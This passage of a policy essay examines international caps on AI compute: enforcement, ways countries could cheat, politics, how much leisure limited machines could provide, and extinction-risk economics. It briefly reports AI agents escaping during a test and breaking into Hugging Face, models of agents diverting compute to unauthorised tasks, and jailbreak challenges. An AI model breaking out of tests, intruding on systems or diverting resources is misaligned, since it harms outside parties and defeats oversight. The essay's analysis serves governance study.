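MIRI's draft would give each country 120 days to find all its large clusters of AI chips and bring them into declared facilities. A cluster is large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Hardly any individuals own that much. Owners would keep their chips, and those who had to move them to a bigger data centre could use them remotely, as customers of cloud services already do.

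Countries would record the type, number and location of the chips, with serial numbers where possible. They would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making them.

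Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and the electricity they use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find one with about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100.

Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing, because running an existing model would be legal and training a large new one would not. With current methods, chips have to exchange much more data when training a model than when running one, so inspectors could connect them with cables too slow for training. They could also install tamper-proof cameras, measure heat and power use, and repeat some of the declared work to see whether they got the same result. If they still couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Checks built into the chips could replace many inspections, but the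 team thinks good ones would take two to five years to develop.

Anyone who wanted to train a model using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit the code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. A central technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also allow larger runs for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Under this exception, the pharmacist's town might get a better machine for checking prescriptions, but it would have to keep its old general-purpose steward.

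### Restricting research

A limit on chips would achieve little if researchers kept finding ways to do more with fewer of them. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research that would make general AI much more capable, reduce the compute it needs, spread training across many small sites, or produce better AI chips. The technical body would supervise some of this work and ban the rest. Countries could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. Research on particular uses, such as finding new drugs, would stay legal.

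The team estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers in total and that only a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. Officials could interview such people, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The draft also promises asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

One precedent is American law, which since 1946 has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even someone outside the government. But the courts have never settled whether this violates free speech. Nuclear weapons research was also mostly secret government work when the law began, whereas thousands of people already know how to train a language model, and much of what they know is in published papers.

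Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea", but they include one because a cap on compute wouldn't hold for long without it.

### How quickly would a fixed cap weaken?

Suppose better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with g times less compute each year. After t years, a run at the legal limit is worth

equivalent compute = C × g^t

where C is the cap and the equivalent is in terms of today's algorithms.

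| Gain in efficiency each year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1.8 | 5.8 | 19 |
| 3 times | 3 | 27 | 243 |
| 6 times | 6 | 216 | 7,776 |

If training becomes 3 times more efficient each year, a developer who obeys a cap of 10^24 FLOP could after three years build a model that would take 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to train today. That is more than 10^25 FLOP, a level that GPT-4 was the first model to pass. If training becomes 6 times more efficient each year, the equivalent would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

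The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, and it is quite uncertain. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 5 to 14 months, a gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. A rate of 6 is just above that range. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition that found a gain of 2.5 times a year.

Progress might be slower under a cap. Hans Gundlach and colleagues reported in 2025 that much of the measured gain came from methods that help large training runs far more than small ones, so developers would lose some of that gain if their runs could no longer grow. The research ban should slow progress further. If it cut the yearly gain from 3-fold to 1.5-fold, three years of progress would be worth about 3.4 times as much compute instead of 27. But progress can also come in sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that one invention,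 the transformer design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary compute 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of normal progress.

Governments could lower the cap every year to keep up, and all three proposals allow for changes, but a lower cap is harder to enforce. If the cap started at 10^24 FLOP and had to fall by a factor of 3 each year, it would reach 10^22 in a little over four years. If it had to fall by a factor of 6 each year, it would get there in about two and a half. Sixteen H100 chips can perform 10^22 FLOP in a week, so inspectors would have to search for clusters small enough to fit in an office, and eventually for home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

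### Getting more from a permitted machine

A cap on training doesn't stop a user from running a finished model for longer. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1 percent of its attempts but can recognise a correct answer. If each attempt is independent, 300 attempts give it about a 95 percent chance of solving the problem, with no extra training compute. Aguirre's limits cover running as well as training, so they would restrict some of this, but his speed limit is high enough to allow a great deal of it.

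Developers can also copy abilities from a stronger model by training a weaker one on its answers, a method called distillation. By the rule of thumb above, training a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens of such answers takes about 9 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft. The copy usually falls short of the original, and a model that only imitates the best existing model can't exceed it by much. But a small laboratory could come much closer to that model than its own compute would otherwise allow.

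Under either method, it matters when a cap starts. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models didn't seem capable enough to help much in building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. If a model can do AI research itself, they say, governments would also have to control how people run it, which requires far more intrusive checks. Since then, as Amodei describes, AI systems have taken on much more of the research at AI companies. A cap that began now with the 2025 thresholds would therefore achieve less, and inspectors would have a harder job.

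### Could a country cheat?

On the team's assumptions, 16 H100 chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would need only 12 days, and the team isn't sure anyone would find it. The cluster would cost roughly $31 million at 2025 prices, which many governments and companies could afford. It would need about 32 years to exceed Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP.

A high cap is much harder to break in secret than a low one, because a cheat would need an enormous data centre. But it also allows far more capable machines, so a low cap is safer if everyone obeys it. A country could also spread its chips over many sites, each too small to declare, and try to train one model on all of them. MIRI's draft forbids this, and its research ban is partly meant to keep the technique from improving.

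Anyone who broke the cap would also have to keep their staff quiet. Some people running a secret project might fear superintelligence themselves, and asylum would give them a way to report it. Other countries could request an inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours.

However, each inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries use their own satellites and spies. A refusal would also look suspicious, but that is a weak basis for accusing a nuclear power of breaking a treaty.

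Punishing a nuclear power would be harder still. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes penalties that start with trade restrictions and visa bans. If these fail, countries could launch narrow cyber or military attacks on sites developing superintelligence, even in countries that never signed. The attackers would have to publicly justify the attacks and stop once the work stopped. The threat might restrain a small country, but bombing an American or Chinese data centre could start the kind of war the agreement is supposed to prevent.

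### Who would watch the inspectors?

A global cap would give whoever controlled it a great deal of power. Under MIRI's draft, two governments would decide what kinds of AI everyone else could build, and could veto any change. They would have lists of the world's large AI clusters and information about the people able to use them. A government that wanted to harass a scientist could accuse her of doing banned research.

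Scher and colleagues reply that the current race is more dangerous. They say that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict exports, and they suggest narrow powers and shared control to prevent abuse.

This is a good reason to prefer a cap to an unrestricted race, but a weaker reason to let two countries run the cap. Aguirre suggests that chips could need permission from several authorities, such as any five out of seven, to keep working. No single authority could then shut down a rival's chips, and the system would keep working if some of them refused to cooperate. Miotti would have an international agency set the thresholds, but its members would still have to negotiate who controlled the agency.

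Aguirre also thinks a cap needs much less surveillance than people fear. Only a handful of companies would have to cooperate, and their chips could report how much computation they did without revealing the data. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering a signed message from a known station. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer within one millisecond would put the chip at most 150 kilometres away. These methods would work well for large data centres, but not for old chips that lack the necessary features, or for checking what a researcher does with a notebook.

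### Would rivals trust one another?

A country that obeys a cap has to believe that its rivals are doing the same. It may also fear what a rival that got ahead anyway would do. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider what could happen if the United States alone obtains AI that outperforms people at most or all thinking tasks. Other governments might expect it to use that AI to threaten their survival, and might attack first. They could wrongly fear this even if such an advantage were technically impossible.

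Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten them. It could send *costly signals*, such as a public promise that it could not break without damaging its reputation. Or it could give *foreclosure guarantees*, actions that would make it very difficult or impossible to threaten them later.

Promises would be hard to trust for two reasons. First, the reward for breaking one might be enormous. An aggressive government could make the same promise as a peaceful one, wait until it had the advantage, then decide its reputation no longer mattered. Second, governments change. Even if China believed the current president, it would know that someone else might be president when the AI was ready, or the same president might behave differently with so much power.

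Patell and Guest conclude that complete reassurance would be very difficult if rivals were certain that the United States would get a decisive advantage and use it. But rivals doubt both points, so partial reassurance might be enough to stop them from attacking. Reassurance could also help a compute cap work, because a country that worries less about being attacked has less reason to cheat. A cap that works removes much of the need for reassurance, since nobody has the dangerous machine. With both approaches, a government may change its mind after making a promise. For example, it may promise to stay below a cap and then reconsider once it thinks one more training run would win the race.

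Military secrecy also makes a cap harder to enforce, because armed forces will not want foreign inspectors in their data centres. These may hold more than 16 H100s' worth of chips for reasons unrelated to AI. MIRI's draft agreement allows more automatic checks and less access for inspectors at such sites. This makes the agreement easier to sign but weakens inspection where a government could best hide a project.

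### When should a cap end?

Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might have to last for decades. They would lift it only when researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems and agreed that the methods would work for superintelligence. Miotti would let an international agency lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that people could build such systems safely. Neither Miotti nor Scher and colleagues say exactly what evidence would be enough.

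Finke examined earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. The treaties mostly set rules for countries that want to leave early. Leaving can also be contentious. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many other members still don't recognise its withdrawal.

Finke wants any condition for relaxing the cap to be easy to check and to track the real danger, but these aims often conflict. A date is easy to check but doesn't show whether relaxing the cap would be safe. Counting AI accidents is also fairly easy, but a period with few accidents under a cap doesn't show that stronger machines would be safe, and someone who wants to keep the cap could cause accidents on purpose. A panel of experts could judge the danger more directly, but governments might not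 accept its verdict.

Safety tests can also give false confidence. Finke describes a system that testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to trick into producing harmful answers. None of them succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If the first result had been the condition for lifting a cap, the cap would have been lifted too soon.

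Finke therefore recommends a first period of five years, during which a new organisation would work out conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The member countries would then have to agree to these conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. A country could leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builder has taken to complete a very large data centre. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the other members could make sure the departing country had no means of building superintelligence.

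A deadline would give negotiators a reason to settle the question, but any member that wanted the cap to end could refuse every proposal and wait. As Finke recognises, developers could also stockpile chips and ideas to use once the cap expired. And if algorithms kept improving threefold each year, a cap that wasn't lowered would permit the equivalent of 243 times as much compute by the end of the five years.

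### A duty is not a ban

No country has a cap like those in the three proposals. The European Union's AI Act has a compute threshold, but companies may still train and sell models that cross it. A company whose general-purpose model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train has to notify the European Commission. Unless the company can show that the model poses no exceptional risk, it must also test the model, reduce serious dangers, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. MIRI's draft would make the same training run illegal, since its limit is ten times lower.

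The European rule is useful for a future cap because it requires companies to measure their compute, and officials learn to check it. But a company that files the required paperwork can make its next model as powerful as it likes. Keep the Future Human also criticises the act for exempting military AI and for not treating AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk.

### Where the politics stands

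In 2026, some of the people building the most powerful systems began to argue publicly for slowing down. A July letter was titled "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

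Companies also stopped some of their own work after the escapes and break-ins of the summer. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and in September announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses show that a company can stop when it is worried enough. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again, and none could make its rivals pause too.

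On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor might notice a company ignoring its own safety rules, but the accord would not stop the company from training a larger model.

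The United States and China have also started to talk. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed talks on AI's risks and benefits, as well as a channel for reporting incidents.

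US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the leaders were to take the dialogue further at a meeting in Shenzhen the following week. It adds that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

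Even the incident channel needs a lot of work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. One they would likely share is an agent breaking into computers in the other country, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

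MIRI's team expected governments to adopt its draft in stages. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on vital infrastructure, and would start tracking their own chips. They would then set up secure communication between senior officials and warn each other before large training runs. Later, they would test inspections together and negotiate limits. MIRI argues that political will often seems missing until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly creates it.

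The incident channel resembles part of the second step, although the two countries haven't completed the first. Governments would use it to report accidents after they happened, whereas notice of training runs would show each government what the other was about to build. The two countries would also have to discuss hardware before they could agree on a cap. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that negotiators kept export controls on chips out of the talks when Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in September.

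## How much leisure could limited machines provide?

If governments agreed to cap machine intelligence and the cap held, the machines it allowed might still give people much of the leisure they had hoped for. How much would depend on which jobs the machines could do and how closely people would have to watch them.

### Need by need

The table gives judgements for six basic needs. These judgements are based partly on what machines do now and partly on guesswork, and nobody has tested them.

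| Need | What narrow systems and robots could plausibly do | What probably needs people, or general and autonomous machines |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Nearly all growing, processing and packing | Sick animals, delicate crops, unusual repairs |
| Energy | Nearly all generation and routine control | Storm damage, building new lines |
| Transport | Most driving and warehouse work | Breakdowns, awkward loads, frail passengers |
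| Housing | Factory-made parts and standard new homes | Repairing and altering old buildings |
| Medicine | Scans, laboratory tests, dispensing, much drug research | Examinations, unclear symptoms, emergencies |
| Care | Lifting, cleaning, watching for falls | Washing, comforting, minding children |

Narrow machines do best where people can arrange the surroundings to suit them. A farmer can plant an orchard in straight rows for a picking robot, and a power company can build a solar farm from thousands of identical panels. Even without AGI, American farms need very few workers, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities.

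Housing is harder because land would stay scarce and old buildings differ so much. A factory can make identical bathrooms, but a plumber who opens a wall in a ninety-year-old house doesn't know what she will find.

In medicine, a machine that could discuss any symptom but never act could supply much of the expertise. People would still have to examine patients, give injections and take responsibility for decisions. Patients might therefore get excellent treatment while doctors and nurses went on working.

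Care probably requires the most generality and autonomy. A robot that looked after the pharmacist's mother would have to cook, help her wash, notice when she was confused and deal with a fall, unsupervised in a cluttered flat. But it wouldn't have to be cleverer than an ordinary carer. Keep the Future Human proposes lower liability for trustworthy assistants of this kind, which are general and autonomous but weak.

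None of the six needs seems to require superintelligence. A farm could use machines that lack generality, a clinic could use machines that lack autonomy, and a home could use machines of modest intelligence. The main drawback of such limits is that people have to keep supervising the machines.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. About one American job in seven is in health care or social assistance. Suppose machines never take any of these jobs but do the work in all the others, with people spending some fraction of the old hours on supervision and repairs. If everyone shared the remaining work equally, a 40-hour week would shrink as follows:

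| Old hours still needed outside health and care | Average week |
|---|---|
| None | 5.7 hours |
| One fifth | 12.6 hours |
| Half | 22.9 hours |

Limited machines could provide more leisure than the fifteen-hour week Keynes had in mind if they needed only light supervision, but heavy supervision would leave people with something closer to a part-time job. The calculation leaves out unpaid work at home and assumes that former accountants can retrain as nurses, so the actual working week would probably be longer.

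### What present systems deliver

Programmers have handed over more of their work to AI than almost anyone else, so software is a good place to look for evidence. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that its engineers should double their output within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are packages of code changes that a developer submits for approval.

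By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, compared with 21.2 in early 2025. Because some of this increase may have had other causes, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate was a gain of 46 percent. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so the researchers treat the result as an upper bound and not as typical of the industry.

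The extra code created more work for the people who checked it. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers didn't undo changes more often, which is reassuring, but this measure would miss faults that nobody had noticed.

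None of the gain seems to have become leisure. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside working hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. Part of the increase may not reflect extra working time, since each additional pull request leaves another timestamp, but there is no sign that anyone worked shorter hours.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured both how much code developers wrote with AI tools and how much software they released. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who used all the available kinds of tool made 180 percent more commits (saved changes to code), but they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent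 more releases (finished versions that people can install).

The effect on users was smaller still. More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps during the first three months did not increase in any of them. The study measures quality only indirectly and omits software that companies build for themselves, so it may miss some benefits.

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review code and prepare releases. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights,

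output = (½ × M⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where M is the machine's contribution, H is the human contribution, and both start at 1. The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity, since 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If M doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21 percent. If M grows without limit, output rises by only 26 percent. The equal weights are an assumption, but with any weights there is a ceiling as long as the human part stays fixed. Restrepo's bottleneck work would limit a whole economy in much the same way if machines couldn't take it over.

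If machines never improved beyond present systems, the world would still make some progress as people learned to use them. A study by He and colleagues found that developers produced about 1.5 times their earlier output after three months of using AI, and about twice as much after nine. Other industries have barely begun to learn to use AI. But most workers don't produce something that a computer can write and test in minutes, so the gains in software probably overstate what today's machines could do elsewhere.

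### How many hours would that free?

If workers took a productivity gain entirely as leisure, they would produce the same amount in less time:

hours freed = H × g / (1 + g)

where H is the present working week and g is the gain. For a 40-hour week, the choice of measure matters a great deal. The smallest figure in the table comes from *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which estimated that AI writes 29 percent of Python functions in the United States and has raised code contributions by 3.6 percent.

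| Measure of output | Gain | New week | Hours freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code contributions, *Who is using AI to code?* | 3.6% | 38.6 hours | 1.4 |
| Releases, Demirer and colleagues | 30% | 30.8 hours | 9.2 |
| Pull requests, He and colleagues | 46% | 27.4 hours | 12.6 |
| Commits, Demirer and colleagues | 180% | 14.3 hours | 25.7 |

If output is measured in releases, programmers could take a little more than one day off each week. Counting commits would suggest that they could already have Keynes's fifteen-hour week, but releases are closer to what customers want.

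The gain would be smaller if spread across the economy. If half of all working hours became 30 percent more productive and everyone shared the benefit, each person would gain about 4.6 hours a week. People have also never taken all of a productivity gain as leisure. At the historical rate that Andreescu and colleagues found, even a 30 percent gain for everybody would shorten a 40-hour week by only about an hour and a half.

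### The case for stopping at tools

These figures describe today's machines, but a limit on machine intelligence could still allow much better ones. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that people could have extremely capable AI without building a single agent that pursues its own long-term goals. He called this approach *comprehensive AI services*. In a pharmacy, one service would forecast demand, another would check prescriptions and a third would plan deliveries, each stopping when it finished its bounded task.

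Drexler thought AI research could become a set of such services. Some would propose designs, some would test them, and people would choose which to build. If so, recursive self-improvement could happen without any one machine improving itself, and the services could outperform people in every field while people kept control of the goals.

Aguirre also wants people to build powerful tools instead of AGI. Keep the Future Human argues that AGI would absorb power rather than grant it, so a company or country that won the race might lose control to the AGI it built. Aguirre doesn't rule out people later deciding to build a controllable AGI, or even to let machines run the world, but he wants them to understand the science first and to decide together.

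The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes new technologies, has published a scenario of how people might live with Tool AI in 2035. In it, people have deliberately kept advanced AI under human direction and use it in fields such as science and medicine. The scenario makes this choice easier to picture, but it can't show that a society would stick to it.

In a world of tools, the pharmacist would probably work much less. Drexler's services could do most of her tasks, but somebody would still have to decide what the pharmacy was for, handle disputes and approve unusual orders. This arrangement might suit people who would miss being needed.

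### Would tools stay tools?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tools for two reasons. A tool that waits for a person to approve each step is slower and more expensive than an agent that acts without approval, so firms will remove the person. Agents can also become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend more time on.

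The company that He and colleagues studied offers some support for the economic argument. Developers produced more code than reviewers could read, so the company let AI do more of the checking, though nobody there had set out to take people out of code review.

The GitHub data are evidence for the opposite view. Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, raised releases by 10 percent, and agents working alongside the developer raised them by another 20 percent. Together these increases come to about 32 percent, roughly the whole gain from all the tools. Agents working alone increased the number of commits but seem to have added very little to finished software. Gwern could reply that these agents will add more once firms stop waiting for human reviewers, and the data can't rule this out.

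Drexler replies that an agent with a bounded job can still be a service. A delivery robot chooses its own route, but it needs no goals for what happens after the parcel arrives. This answers part of Gwern's argument, since firms could gain much of the speed of agents without giving any machine an open-ended goal. His reply is weaker for jobs such as running a company, which have no natural end and where a machine that keeps planning may do better than one that stops.

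Aguirre's liability rules would instead change what agents cost. Aviation suggests that such rules can last. Some airliners have been able to land automatically since the 1960s, but regulators still require two pilots on large passenger flights, even though airlines would save money with fewer. However, regulators can easily see who is in a cockpit. A firm that quietly lets its pharmacy software approve its own orders is much harder to catch, so firms would probably keep their software from acting as an agent only where somebody checked.

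### How much extinction risk is more wealth worth?

If stopping at tools means giving up some wealth and leisure, people have to decide how much danger they would accept to get the rest. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones presents a simple model of this choice. In the model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone, and a planner chooses how long to use it.

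The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a number called γ, which also measures risk aversion. When γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. When γ is above 1, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

Jones sets the value of a year of life today at six times a year's consumption, based on what Americans pay to avoid small risks of death. If m is the number of times consumption multiplies, this makes wellbeing

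- 6 + ln m for logarithmic utility
- 7 − 1/m for γ = 2
- 6.5 − 1/(2m²) for γ = 3

All three equal 6 today, when m is 1, and death counts as 0. A gamble breaks even when its average result is as good as staying put, so

break-even risk = 1 − 6 / (wellbeing after the gain)

| Consumption multiplies by | Logarithmic utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 | 28% | 13% | 8% |
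| 55 | 40% | 14% | 8% |
| Any amount, without limit | Approaches 100% | 14% | 8% |

With γ = 2, even infinite wealth isn't worth a 15 percent chance of extinction, because it can raise wellbeing only from 6 to 7.

Jones asks when the planner should stop using the AI. The planner stops as soon as another year of growth isn't worth another year of danger, which happens before the total risk reaches break-even. If the risk is 1 percent a year, a planner with logarithmic utility uses the AI for 40 years, multiplies consumption by 55 and accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, quotes Jones as finding this surprising. With γ = 2 and the same annual risk, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the planner stops at once in every case. Jones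 made up both annual risk figures to illustrate the model, and nobody knows the real risk.

The simple model compares fast growth with no growth, which biases the result towards taking the risk, because tools would also make people richer. Suppose tools alone could triple consumption, and a more dangerous machine could then raise it to 55 times today's level. The break-even risk of that second step is 29 percent with logarithmic utility, 4.5 percent with γ = 2 and 0.9 percent with γ = 3. Better tools therefore weaken the case for risking a more powerful machine.

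Jones's model assigns no value to free time, so someone who hates working might gain more from full automation than the consumption figures suggest. But to justify even a 10 percent risk of extinction, the stronger machines would have to make life about 11 percent better overall than it was with tools. Retirement and lottery wins have only moderate effects, so there is little reason to expect that much from ending the last few hours of work.

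Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similarly cautious result with a more detailed model. With realistic risk aversion, their planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might refuse to develop AI that could do every job if that risk couldn't be eliminated. The case for refusing goes away only if wellbeing can rise without limit, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

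Companies, unlike a planner, don't have to weigh the danger to everyone. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert some of their computing power to unauthorised tasks, which raises the risk of a loss for all firms. Under certain conditions, each firm installs too much AI because it ignores its effect on that shared risk, and a small coordinated cut makes people better off. A general cut is not always an improvement, though, because in an example with two industries, expanding AI in one of them reduces the total diversion and helps people.

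Jones notes an important exception to his caution: if AI greatly reduced disease and ageing, even a cautious planner might accept a large risk. Extra years of life can be weighed directly against the risk of losing life, while extra wealth may lose its value quickly.

### People also die while waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) starts from this exception. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe for the people in it. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for a patient with a fatal heart condition, who has to decide whether and when to have it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

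He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then increase the average person's life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below

1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent

If it added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33 percent. Both figures compare launching now with never launching. When people can wait while researchers make the technology safer, Bostrom's equations imply that they should keep waiting as long as

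r × p > d × (1 − p) − 1/1,400

where p is the current risk that a launch kills everyone, r is the yearly rate at which research reduces that risk, and d is the yearly chance of dying from something else. The left side is the danger that another year of research would remove. The right side is the cost of waiting, mainly the chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded.

The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how long to wait if research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year. In the last column, people also value each later year of life 3 percent less than the one before.

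| Risk at the start | Best wait | Best wait with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

If safety research makes no progress and the risk is 50 percent, people who don't discount future years should launch immediately, because they gain nothing by waiting and the possible centuries of life outweigh the danger. Discounting makes most of those centuries count for very little, so people who discount should never launch.

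People would also disagree about when to launch. The pharmacist's mother may have only a few years left, so she has more reason to hurry than her grandson, who can wait for a safer machine. Bostrom adds that poor and sick people have less to lose and more to gain, so giving their interests extra weight favours an earlier launch. The mother might still prefer to wait for her grandson's sake, and he might want to hurry for hers.

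Bostrom suggests moving quickly until AGI is technically possible and then pausing before using it widely, usually for some months or a few years. Researchers could learn most at that point because they would have the real system to study. He warns that an earlier pause might use up people's patience, move the work to secret military projects or become a permanent ban. But he doesn't claim that his models alone justify any policy.

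The July attack on Hugging Face began during a test, which is a problem for this plan. If a dangerous machine can escape while researchers study it, some of the risk comes before launch, and hurrying to the testing stage is less safe than Bostrom's models suggest.

His death rate also overstates the harm of short delays. To give people an average of 40 more years, he assumes that each person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population, because most people are not yet old. With a rate of 0.8 percent, the best wait for a starting risk of 20 percent rises from 8 months to about 11 years. That is a little too long, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is probably much closer to the right answer than 8 months.

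A quick launch might extend the life of the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, but he calls speeding up AI in present circumstances abhorrent. He is 58 and worries that AI may keep him from reaching 65. He and Bostrom disagree partly about what matters besides a person's own lifespan. Nobody can ask eight billion people to agree to a launch the way a patient agrees to an operation, and many of them would refuse a gamble that might also kill their children.

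### Do future people count?

Bostrom's paper deliberately considers only people who are already alive. This assumption matters more than almost any other, because extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, whereas a delay would do them little or no harm if humanity survives it.

Future people are fairly easy to add to Bostrom's model. With his death rate, a starting risk of 20 percent and research that reduces that risk by 10 percent a year, the best wait grows from 8 months to about 7 years if all future people together count as much as everyone alive today. It grows to about 26 years if they count nine times as much. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, counting future people, very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

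Giving future people more weight doesn't always favour waiting. A war or an engineered disease could also end humanity, and superintelligence might help prevent that. If such dangers are large and growing, delay puts future people at risk too.

Some philosophers deny that a person who never exists has lost anything, so they would give these people no weight. But someone can hold that view and still care about extinction, because most people alive today want their families and societies to continue. A model that counts only the length and quality of each person's life leaves out that desire.

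Jones's model also includes future people, since its planner adds up wellbeing over all future years. But the size and length of the future cancel out of the equation, because growth and extinction affect every later year in the same proportion. How much people value extra wealth therefore determines his answer, while Bostrom's depends mainly on how many years of life superintelligence would add and whose lives count.

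On either view, people would lose less by waiting if limited machines improved medicine. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will soon fall by 90 percent without superintelligence. They could then wait perhaps 50 years for safer machines, because most of them would still be alive to benefit. Narrow systems that find new drugs might make this possible, although Luuk's point about slow tests applies strongly to ageing, where a trial could take decades. If these systems succeeded, the pharmacist's mother would have much less reason to hurry.
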